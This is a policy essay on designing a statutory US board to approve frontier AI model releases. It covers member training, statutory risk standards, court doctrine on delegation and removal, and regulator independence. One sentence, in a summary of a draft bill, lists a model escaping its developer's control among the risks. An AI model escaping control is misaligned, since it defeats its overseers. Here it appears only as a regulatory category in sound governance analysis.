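The judges also studied basic statistics, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, thanked the organizers for "lifting the veil" on regression analysis. The judges took up economists' concepts, but their opinions contained no more statistical language afterward, and possibly less.

*Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) found a similar limit. It examined 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006, some of them by judges who had taken basic economics courses at Manne's center. Appeals are expensive, so the study treated an appeal as a sign that one side thought the judge had made a mistake. In simple cases, parties appealed the decisions of trained judges less often. In the 222 cases that involved complex economic evidence, the study found no sign that training made a difference.

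An appeal is only a rough sign of a mistake, and judges who choose to study economics may differ from those who don't. Wright also worked at George Mason University, which houses the center, but that would give him a reason to exaggerate the benefits of training. This makes the failure to find any benefit in complex cases more believable, and the disputed test would be a complex case.

The third study concerns the state commissions that decide how much profit electricity and gas companies may earn for their investors. In 2008, a yearly workshop for commissioners and their staff added six hours of lectures on finance. *The Utility of Finance* (Azgad-Tromer and Talley, 2017) compared commissions that had taken the lectures with commissions that had attended the workshop but not those lectures. The trained commissions allowed returns about half a percentage point lower, when the average was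 about 10 percent. That brought them closer to what financial theory recommends, but the difference was statistically significant only after adjusting for factors such as company size and debt. The lectures also taught commissioners to allow higher returns for riskier companies, but there was no clear evidence that the trained commissions did this any better. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Talley gave the lectures.

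None of these studies is conclusive alone, but together they suggest that a short course can move officials toward their teachers' conclusions without making them noticeably better at judging technical evidence. After two weeks of lectures, a release board could be more frightened of AI, or less, and still misread the test. This is a good reason to spend most of the training on exercises with real reports, and to check afterward whether members can find the flaws in a report they haven't seen before.

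### Who should write the materials

Manne's institute invited both conservative and liberal economists to teach. But George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that the liberals had to teach subjects far from their own, and added that a "liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". Manne said he raised $10,000 from each of ten major corporations within a few weeks, with a letter that emphasized antitrust law.

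Ash and colleagues think the course persuaded judges because it was rigorous. Skeptical judges would have seen through propaganda, but they trusted economists with academic reputations to protect. The course taught only mainstream economics, so a reviewer who checked the lectures for errors might have found none. The choice of topics mattered more. A course for the nine board members could spend ten hours on technologies that turned out safer than people feared and one hour on industrial accidents. Even if every lecture were accurate, the members would arrive at their first case expecting a false alarm. A course designed by people who expect a catastrophe could have the opposite effect.

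*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 ordinary Americans, chosen at random to be representative of the country, who would receive a three-month briefing on AI and then serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions", the documents in which developers set out the values and rules a model should follow, but they wouldn't rule on releases. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Developers, research organizations and members of the public could submit candidate constitutions, although a public submission would need 100,000 signatures.

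Three months is enough time to learn a good deal, and far longer than the judges had. But experts from government and industry would compile the materials, and developers would also submit constitutions for the council to choose from. A company's staff could therefore help teach the citizens what makes a good constitution before the citizens consider the company's own. Frazier expects CAISI to vet the materials. CAISI would also analyze the submissions, and it could reconvene the council and suggest amendments when AI capabilities changed. The citizens would choose the constitutions but depend on CAISI for most of what they knew about them.

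A committee of NRC managers and staff, including some from its regional offices, sets the agency's curriculum. That keeps the industry from writing the course, though an agency can also pass on its own habits. For a release board, permanent staff could reasonably write the parts on statistics and the statute, where there are recognized right answers. On disputed questions, such as how well a written test measures laboratory skill, it would be safer for specialists from each side to write their own account and reply to the other's. Publishing all the course material that isn't secret would let outsiders notice what was left out. Developers could explain their models at hearings, where the evaluators can respond.

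### The people who prepare the file

If the nine members served part-time, they would learn about the disputed test mainly from a summary by their staff. Whoever wrote it would decide whether to report on the first page that twice as many volunteers succeeded with the model or that the difference wasn't statistically significant, both of which are true. The staff's training and loyalties could therefore matter as much as the members'.

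Nguyen and colleagues want to make AI evaluation a profession, with stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest, so that it is more than "a waystation to frontier company employment". They also suggest scholarships that students would repay by working in public service, a method the intelligence community uses to compete with private salaries. This seems sensible but slow, because a student who began a four-year degree in 2027 would not be ready until 2031, and the board would need evaluators long before that.

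Until then, Nguyen and colleagues would have developers lend technical staff to help build shared testing tools. These engineers would know the newest models, which public employees may never have worked with. But they would also expect to return to their employers, and they would influence what the tools can detect. In a similar situation, the NRC lets technical experts who have never qualified as inspectors help with an inspection only under the guidance of someone who has. A board could let a developer's engineer set up the model while one of its permanent employees designed the test and wrote the summary.

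That works only if the employee knows enough to notice what the engineer leaves out, and CAISI, with its small budget, is unlikely to have many such people to spare. The board members would therefore need some protection, such as the right to see each volunteer's results and to hear from any staff who disagreed with the summary.

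## How clearly the statute must define the board's task

Nine well-trained members can read a file correctly and still disagree about what they are supposed to decide. In the biological-weapons case, one might think the board should keep dangerous models off the market, another that it should weigh the danger against the benefits, and a third that it should only check whether the developer had followed its own safety plan. The act can specify the task or leave the choice to the members.

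### Aims for legislators, means for experts

One common defense of expert bodies relies on a division of labor. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argued in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) that citizens should choose society's aims, including how much of one aim to give up for another, while legislators, officials and experts should work out the means. Citizens remain in charge even if they understand few of the means, because the experts are carrying out the citizens' choice. For a statutory board, Congress would write the aims into the act on the voters' behalf, and the members would work out whether a particular release was compatible with those aims.

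Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, developed a stricter test in *Unelected Power* (2018). Tucker would let a legislature hand a task to an independent agency only under certain conditions, including these:

- The legislature can specify the goal.
- Society's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled.
- Politicians would find it hard to stick to the policy if they kept control of it.
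- The agency's tools are likely to work, and experts outside the agency can judge how it uses them.
- The agency doesn't have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

A central bank with an inflation target meets most of these conditions. A release board easily meets the condition about politicians, since a president who wants a model released before a rival country's has a reason to overlook a bad test. It does worse on the others. Americans don't agree on how much risk from AI is acceptable, and many of the outside experts work for developers. The condition about values is the hardest to meet, because whenever the board refuses a release, it gives up some benefit to reduce the chance of a disaster. Congress could bring the board closer to meeting Tucker's test by deciding, before any case arises, how much benefit is worth giving up.

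### The value judgment inside a technical finding

The argument from inductive risk, which comes from the philosophy of science, suggests that aims and means can't be fully separated. In 1953 Richard Rudner pointed out that no experiment makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand better evidence that a drug is free of a deadly poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

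Suppose *p* is the probability that releasing the disputed model leads to mass harm, *L* is the loss if it does, and *C* is the loss from withholding a model that would have done no such harm. Blocking the model has the lower expected loss when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

If mass harm would be 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the board should block the model when the chance of mass harm is above 1 percent. It should therefore block the model if the chance is 2 percent and allow it if the chance is 0.2 percent. If mass harm would be 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent and the board should block the model in both cases. If it would be only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent and the board should allow the model in both. Two biologists who agree that the chance is 0.2 percent can therefore disagree about the ruling without either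 having made a scientific mistake.

The probability theorist Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let someone else decide what to do. On his view, the board's biologists would report a probability of 2 percent, and a ratio chosen by Congress would determine the ruling. But Rudner had already answered that accepting that the probability is 2 percent also means accepting a claim on incomplete evidence.

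In a 2000 paper, Heather Douglas found value judgments at an even earlier stage. She discussed studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting borderline growths as cancer makes the chemical look more dangerous and raises the risk of unnecessary regulation, while leaving them out raises the risk that people will be exposed to a real danger.

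The same thing could happen in the disputed test. Suppose two of the ten volunteers who succeeded with the model produced plans with a flaw that might not matter in practice. An evaluator could honestly count those two as successes or as failures, but counting them as failures would raise the probability that chance alone would produce such a gap from 23 percent to 53 percent.

The argument shows that somebody has to make value judgments when interpreting the evidence, but not that the board should make all of them. Congress can set the ratio or the limit. Evaluators can write their scoring rules before the test begins and publish the result under both ways of counting. Tucker's condition would allow the small judgments that remain, since it excludes only big ones.

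### What the act can settle

A statute can specify the board's purpose, which developers it covers, which harms count, how much risk is acceptable, who has to prove what, how long the board has to decide, what it can order, and who can appeal.

The statute's stated purpose matters most when its other clauses conflict. If the purpose is "to promote innovation and safety", both sides in the biological-weapons case can quote it. The members know which goal comes first if the purpose is to prevent mass casualties, and to protect innovation only as far as that allows.

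Coverage rules written for one power may not suit another. The AI Kill Switch Act, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. That rule may be reasonable for shutting down systems already in wide use, but it would give a release board no power over a new model, which hasn't earned anything yet.

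The statute can define acceptable risk as a number, a ratio between two kinds of mistake, or a comparison with risks that people already accept. Even with a number, which looks the clearest, board members would be estimating the chance of mass harm from trials, other tests and their own judgment. A trial with 60 volunteers, for example, can't show whether that chance is 2 percent or 0.2 percent.

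When the evidence is that weak, the burden of proof can decide the case. The disputed test isn't enough to show either that the model is dangerous or that it is safe. The developer can therefore release the model if the evaluators have to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety. An act that doesn't assign the burden leaves that choice to the board's members, or to the first judge who reviews their ruling.

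Deadlines can have a similar effect. The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced in November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy if the government missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a similar clause in a plan OpenAI published in June, arguing that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that the federal testing center, CAISI, has the staff to keep up with every release.

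Repeating the disputed test properly could take most of those 60 days, since the largest published laboratory trial of novices ran for eight weeks. But if a missed deadline meant refusal, an understaffed board could keep a safe model off the market by doing nothing. A better rule might require members to vote by the deadline on whatever evidence they have.

Penalties need to be large enough to matter to the companies. Under California's SB 1047, a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have cost a developer up to 10 percent of the price of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A board also needs milder remedies, such as approval on conditions, or it will have to choose between refusing a model and approving it unconditionally.

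An appeals clause has to specify who can challenge a ruling, in which court, and whether the ruling stays in force during the appeal. An order to hold back a model should normally stay in force, because a court can't undo a release.

### Harm and safety in the bills

The U.S. texts are fairly precise about how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but much less precise about how likely that harm has to be. The table compares the three texts with the most detailed wording.

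| Text | How much harm | Standard for safety |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties" from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; for cyberattacks and crimes by a model, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | No release if there is an "unreasonable risk" of such harm |
| SB 53 (California, in force) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | The developer's own published framework |
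| FRONTIER (House bill, July 2026 text) | The same figures as SB 53, also in a single incident | Enough mitigation that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |

SB 1047 didn't define "mass casualties" or "unreasonable risk". It listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its safety plan compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. That comparison would help identify one careless company, but if the whole industry were careless, its low standards would look normal.

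The bill offered some guidance on the developer's complaint that the test used a version without safeguards. It required a developer's testing procedure to take safeguards into account "as appropriate" and to assess the risk that someone would modify the model, including by removing its safeguards. An evaluator could have tested the model both with and without safeguards, but the bill didn't specify which result should decide the matter.

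SB 53 and FRONTIER replaced "mass casualties" with a number, which settles how many casualties are enough, but somebody must still decide how likely the harm has to be. FRONTIER requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material". A 2 percent chance of an epidemic would probably count as material, but a 0.2 percent chance might not, even though an epidemic could kill far more than 50 people.

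The threshold also applies only to a "single incident", so if a model helped with six separate attacks that each killed 40 people, 240 people would die without any incident reaching it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft that became FRONTIER, didn't include this restriction.

SB 53 sets no standard that a model must meet before release. It requires the developer to write, publish and follow its own framework. In the legal commentary *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms. California has no realistic way to require more. A board that enforced such a law could check whether the developer in the biological-weapons case had kept its promises, but it couldn't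 object that those promises were too weak.

FRONTIER's standard is more demanding, but it could lead to rulings that many people would reject. A model with a 2 percent chance of causing an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which amounts to 2,000 expected deaths, could pass if its medical research were expected to save 3,000 lives. Someone might reasonably object that the people killed in the epidemic never agreed to be endangered for the sake of the patients saved. The U.S. House text requires a comparison of probabilities and magnitudes but provides no common scale for lives, money and convenience. Private verifiers would propose methods for assessing a developer's safeguards, and the Under Secretary would judge whether those methods were adequate.

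The power to suspend development is worded differently. It requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "present or impending". On one reading, the risk only has to exist now, so a model that could already help with a weapon would qualify. On a narrower reading, the catastrophe itself must be close, so the government would have to wait for signs that somebody was planning an attack. The disputed test could justify action under the first reading but hardly under the second.

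The bill's reporting requirements are broader. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July text, points out that three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" don't require harm. For example, a developer would have to report a stolen model even if the thief hadn't used it. The government would therefore learn about many dangers it had no power to act on.

SB 1047 and FRONTIER both exclude harm from information that is already public. The developer could argue that every fact the model gave the volunteers is in a library, and the evaluators could reply that the model also chose the relevant facts and corrected the volunteers' mistakes. The test was designed to measure that difference, since the other group could use the internet. FRONTIER's wording helps the evaluators a little, because it covers "assistance that is not publicly available" as well as information.

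The other two federal proposals have been less specific in public. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power in the SAFE AI Act to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That phrase doesn't specify a number of deaths or a probability, and "immediate" could cause the same trouble as "imminent". Representative Maloy also said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, which suggests putting the burden of proof on developers.

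In announcing the MONITOR Act, Senator Schiff promised "commonsense regulations" for the most dangerous AI development, Targeted News Service reports. That phrase is too vague for a board to use in deciding a case. MONITOR would require approval before release, so every developer would have to meet its legal standard for approval, including those whose models had raised no concern. That standard therefore matters even more than the wording of an emergency power.

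More precise wording can also weaken a regulator. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's reporting, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A board applying this standard might have to approve a model it thought dangerous because nobody could show that the harm was imminent.

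### What American courts require

Three lines of Supreme Court cases affect how precise an act of Congress has to be. The oldest concerns whether Congress may delegate a decision at all. Since 1928 the Court has asked whether the law contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The Court has rarely struck down a law for lacking one, and has not done so since 1935.

The Court applied the test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect money from telephone companies to subsidize service for poor and rural customers, but it hadn't set the amount. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three because Congress had made clear the general policy and the limits of the commission's power. A private company calculated the payments, but the Court accepted this because the commission remained in charge. FRONTIER's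 use of private verifiers would be easier to defend in court if the Under Secretary kept similar control over them.

An act that told a board to block models posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties would therefore probably be constitutional. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court held that Congress needn't specify exactly how much of a harm is too much. An instruction to "keep AI safe" would be more vulnerable to challenge, especially since the three dissenters in the FCC case wanted a stricter test. Justice Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority, wrote that delegations to independent agencies raise a harder constitutional problem.

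Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress, rather than a general or obscure phrase, before an agency can make decisions of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that a phrase about the "best system of emission reduction" didn't let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) move the country's electricity generation away from coal. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that a 1977 law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency didn't authorize tariffs. Three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought the ordinary meaning of the law was enough to decide the case.

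These cases matter for AI because the government has already used an older law to withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to end all public access. Bullock thinks the government may have had good reason to worry, but describes the powers it used as ad hoc and potentially open to legal challenge. They also gave the company no due process.

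An act that explicitly allowed a board to prohibit a release would remove most of that doubt. But if the nine members used that power to order the whole industry to stop training larger models, a court could well find that Congress had never authorized such an order.

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a law means. They could choose the narrow reading of "imminent" even if all nine board members preferred the broad one.

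Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by letting it decide what is "appropriate". A court then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The Court applied this distinction in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board, a multi-member federal agency, had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after studying its environmental effects. A lower court thought the study should have covered more, but the Supreme Court held that judges should defer substantially to the board on how much such a study needs to cover.

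A release board could therefore expect a judge to defer to its reading of the disputed test, but not to its reading of the act. If Congress wants the board to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk, it should say so explicitly in the act. Bullock warns of a similar problem in the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, auditors could find a developer's precautions inadequate, but it was unclear what would happen next. CAISI might have tried to fill the gap with its own rules, but Bullock thinks a clear enforcement clause would be much safer because courts have been skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

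The constitutional minimum is low, and an act could meet it while leaving the level of acceptable risk almost entirely to nine unelected people. The stronger reason for more detail is that, in a democracy, voters' representatives should make the choices about values.

### Rules that go out of date

Detailed rules can soon become useless. A law written in 2025 might have required developers to give models a written virology test, and a developer could have run that test without anyone learning whether its models helped beginners in a laboratory. Vague rules can fail too. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of the "critical" incidents that companies had to report.

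*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares requirements written as principles with requirements written as rules. A principle might be that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, especially when a regulator doesn't yet know which precautions work.

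They recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, and adding rules as knowledge improves. This recommendation assumes, among other things, that safety practices are still new and that regulators are better at judging a company's precautions than at writing detailed rules. They accept that more rules might be preferable if those assumptions are wrong.

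This approach makes sense for testing methods. Experts still disagree about how to measure what a model adds to a novice's abilities, and a board that had to use one protocol for five years would probably end up with a bad one. But principles without close oversight can produce documents like xAI's framework. FAI praises FRONTIER for not "baking detailed technical standards into law", but the bill would still let an official set minimum requirements and revoke a verifier's license, and those powers make a flexible standard enforceable.

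The case for flexibility is much weaker for the level of acceptable risk. Faster chips can make a test obsolete, but they don't change how bad 100,000 deaths would be. Congress can define the harms, the ratio between mistakes and the burden of proof in detail, and leave the tests and computing thresholds to the board. If people later want more or less protection, that change in values is a good reason for Congress to amend the act.

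A statute can keep its technical parts current by setting review dates. FRONTIER would require a yearly review of the rules for safety frameworks and a review of the coverage thresholds at least every two years. A new threshold couldn't take effect until 180 days after publication. SB 1047 would have required new computing thresholds every year, with the old ones staying in force if the state missed the first deadline. SB 53 is more cautious. It provides for yearly recommendations about whether its definitions need changing, but the recommendations don't themselves change the definitions.

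Even a yearly review may be too slow for models that improve within weeks. Congress could let the board issue temporary testing rules that expire after, say, six months unless the board holds a full consultation. Congress could also make the whole act expire after several years, which would force legislators to examine it again. However, the act's opponents could then abolish the board by blocking a vote on renewal.

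Congress can't keep control by reserving a right to cancel individual rules without the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can overturn an official's decision only by passing a law, which the president must have a chance to sign or veto. Congress can require the board to announce a new rule some months before it takes effect, which would leave time to pass such a law.

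### Discretion for supervisors

However well Congress drafts the act, somebody has to decide each day which records to read and which answers to doubt. In many industries, this is the job of supervisors, public employees who can demand information and have considerable freedom in how they respond to it. Bank examiners, for example, read confidential records, question managers and can press a bank to fix a problem long before anyone goes to court.

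Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision is justified for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Supervisors often work effectively, but they can have real power with limited accountability. Wills would therefore use supervision only if three conditions hold: no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions because no other approach can reduce the risks while preserving the benefits of innovation.

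Discretion can work where fixed rules fail because a supervisor can follow up on what no rule anticipated. In the biological-weapons case, a supervisor inside the company might hear that engineers had improved the model after the test. A rule requiring one test before release might not cover that, but the supervisor could ask for the new version and have evaluators repeat part of the test. Developers might also be more willing to discuss an early worry with someone who can respond informally than with a board that can only approve or refuse.

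The least certain condition is that supervision could achieve its objective. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but hadn't acted forcefully enough. An AI supervisor could fail in the same way, and would also have to understand systems that even their developers don't fully understand.

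The act can restrain supervisors without specifying every step they take. It could let them demand records and require further tests, but let only the board block a model, by recorded vote. Supervisors would have to put significant demands in writing, so that the developer could challenge them before the board and a congressional committee could examine them later. The NRC normally limits how long resident inspectors stay at one nuclear plant, so that they don't become too close to the people who run it. AI supervisors could move between developers for the same reason, although each developer would then want strict rules about what a supervisor could tell the next one.

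## Autonomy from government and from developers

A board has autonomy if it can decide without direction from the government of the day or from the companies it oversees. Moving supervisors between companies keeps them from growing too close to one developer, but it doesn't protect them from a president who can dismiss the board they report to. Rules that protect a board from companies or from the government often make it more vulnerable to the other.

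If Congress sets the board's budget each year, legislators can punish an unpopular ruling by cutting the budget. A levy on developers would reduce that danger, but the board's income would depend on how well the industry was doing. Barring members with industry experience would limit developers' influence, but the board would have to rely on the government's own testers to explain what a model can do. Members whom politicians cannot remove are hard to bully, but it is also hard to replace one whom a developer has won over.

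Government pressure on a board can also originate with a developer. A developer that can't persuade the board's nine members may find it easier to persuade the president.

### Scoring independence on paper

A government can influence a board through how members are appointed and removed, how long they serve, and who controls the budget and staff. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi turned such rules into an index. His *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), which compares agencies in 17 countries, groups the index's questions under five headings: the agency's head, its board members, its relations with government and parliament, its control of its money and organization, and its regulatory powers. Each answer gets a value from 0 to 1. The index averages the answers under each heading, then averages the five results.

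A term of more than eight years scores 1, for example, and a four-year term 0.4. Removal scores 0.67 if the government can dismiss members only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if it can dismiss them at will. Removal is one of six questions about the head and one of six about the members. A board that lost its protection from dismissal would lose 0.67/6, or 0.11, under each of two of the five headings. Its overall score would fall by less than 0.05, even though the president could now replace everyone on it. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, objected to giving every provision the same weight and used a statistical model to estimate how much each one matters.

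Gilardi's index also counts funding from outside the government as a sign of independence. That makes sense for measuring independence from ministers, but an agency funded by the companies it regulates would get the highest score on that question.

Statutes don't show how officials behave. Martino Maggetti compared 16 European agencies in *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

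### Whether independence changes results

Most of the evidence on autonomy comes from central banks, because politicians have a reason to want low interest rates before an election and inflation is easy to measure. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent ones. Economic growth and unemployment were unrelated to independence, so lower inflation did not seem to weaken the economy.

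Economists disagree about what caused the difference. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that where the financial industry strongly opposes inflation, it secures low inflation and also defends the central bank against politicians. On that view, the law itself has little effect. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found in 1992 that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often governments replaced central bank governors was a better predictor of inflation. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) concluded that reforms had the most effect in countries with moderate limits on politicians' power. Countries with strong limits had little to fix, and politicians in countries with weak limits could ignore the new law.

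Klomp and de Haan (2010) reviewed 59 studies and found that published results exaggerated the effect of central bank independence on inflation, but that some effect remained after correcting for this.

There is less research on regulators. Cubbin and Stern (2006) found that developing countries with an electricity law and a more autonomous regulator had more generating capacity per person. Koop and Hanretty (2018) compared competition authorities in wealthy countries and found that those with more formal independence from politicians made better decisions, according to outside ratings. Formal duties to account to politicians made no clear difference. In both cases, governments that cared about good regulation may have granted independence and also hired able people.

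Independence probably helps where officials generally obey the law. None of these studies can show how much it would help a release board, whose greatest success would be a catastrophe that never happened. But Posen's argument suggests that the board's nine members would need organized supporters, such as hospitals or insurers, who would protest if a president pressured them.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

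For a long time, the main protection in the United States was a rule that the president could dismiss members of certain boards only for cause, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving such a cause. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid this because the commission's work was mostly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" rather than executive.

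The Court later narrowed that exception. *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned the board that regulates auditors, whose members the SEC could remove only for good cause. The Court assumed that the president could also remove SEC commissioners only for cause, and held by five votes to four that two layers of protection left the president with too little control. The board remained in place, but the SEC could now remove its members at will. In 2020 the Court also rejected removal protection for an agency with a single director.

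In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, in a short White House email that gave no reason. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Trump had appointed Hanson in 2020, NOTUS reported, and Hanson's current term ran until 2029. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, no president had fired a commissioner since the agency began work in 1975.

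A few weeks earlier, Trump had ordered staff cuts at the NRC and a "wholesale revision" of its safety rules in coordination with the White House. One of the executives beside him at the signing came from a company whose reactor design the NRC had rejected. The agency had said the company failed to supply information about possible accidents.

It is hard to know whether Hanson's dismissal changed any safety decision, but the remaining commissioners now knew they could be dismissed too. The industry didn't necessarily benefit. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional organization, warned that arbitrary removals create regulatory uncertainty and could delay new reactors. AI developers might also worry about such removals, since customers and foreign governments could doubt an approval from a board whose members the president had just removed.

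The U.S. Supreme Court settled the general question in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Trump had fired two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Six justices held that the president was entitled to do so, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court classed all of these powers as executive. A board that could order a developer to hold back a model would almost certainly be classed the same way.

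The majority's argument is partly about legitimacy. If the president controls every official, voters know whom to blame and vote out. The Court also observed that an agency independent of the president tends to become more dependent on Congress. Both points have some merit, but a presidential election is an imprecise way to judge a release decision. Voters choose a president once every four years on dozens of issues, and a president in a second term won't face reelection.

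In *Slaughter*, the Court also endorsed the "unitary executive" theory, which it had rejected in 1988, as the California Law Review essay *A President Unbound* notes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the three dissenting justices argued that the historical evidence was much more mixed than the majority admitted and that the ruling would bring "chaos" to lower courts and agencies. The dissenters and Justice Gorsuch, who was in the majority, also suggested that Congress might never have given agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. Legislators who create an AI board now will know about that control when they decide how much power to give it.

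### What protection a new board could still have

On the same day, the Court voted five to four to uphold removal protection for Federal Reserve governors. It saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to the national banks that Congress created in the country's first decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls this the only exception so far and suggests that the Court may look for similar precedents in future cases. Nothing from those early decades resembles an AI regulator.

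*Slaughter* left other questions open, including how far Congress can protect bodies that only investigate and inform, and officials whom a department head appoints. The likely position for different kinds of AI board is as follows.

| Kind of board | Could it block a release? | Who could remove its members? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, appointed by the president | Yes | The president, at will |
| Federal, appointed by a department head | Yes, if the head could review its rulings | The head, at will, unless the act limits this; it is unsettled whether Congress still may |
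| Federal, only investigating and reporting to Congress | No | Congress could probably limit removal |
| State | Yes, within the state, unless federal law overrides it | Whoever the state's law names |

A federal board can therefore have a veto or secure tenure, but probably not both. Calling it independent wouldn't help. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force is an expert panel whose recommendations determine which screenings health insurers must cover without charge. Congress had provided that its members "shall be independent", but in 2025 the Supreme Court held that the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court's Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements*, 2025). The commerce secretary could have the same powers over an AI board if Congress placed it inside the Commerce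 Department and the secretary appointed its members.

California offers another route, because *Slaughter* concerns the U.S. president's powers, not a governor's. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). California law could give the members of a state board with those powers protected terms. But Congress could override the state's rules, and developers that employ many Californians could pressure the governor.

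At the federal level, Congress can still control how a board votes. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate confirmation, quorums and supermajorities as possible checks on a president's influence. Their effect depends on what happens to the model when the board can't act. Suppose members oppose the release in the biological-weapons case by five votes to four, and the president wants it to go ahead:

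- If the act allows a release unless five members vote to block it, the president only has to dismiss one opponent.
- If a release needs a majority of the members present, dismissing two opponents turns the vote into four to three in favor.
- If a release needs the approval of six of the nine seats, filled or not, dismissing all five opponents still leaves only four votes in favor. The president would need two new members, and the Senate would have to confirm them.

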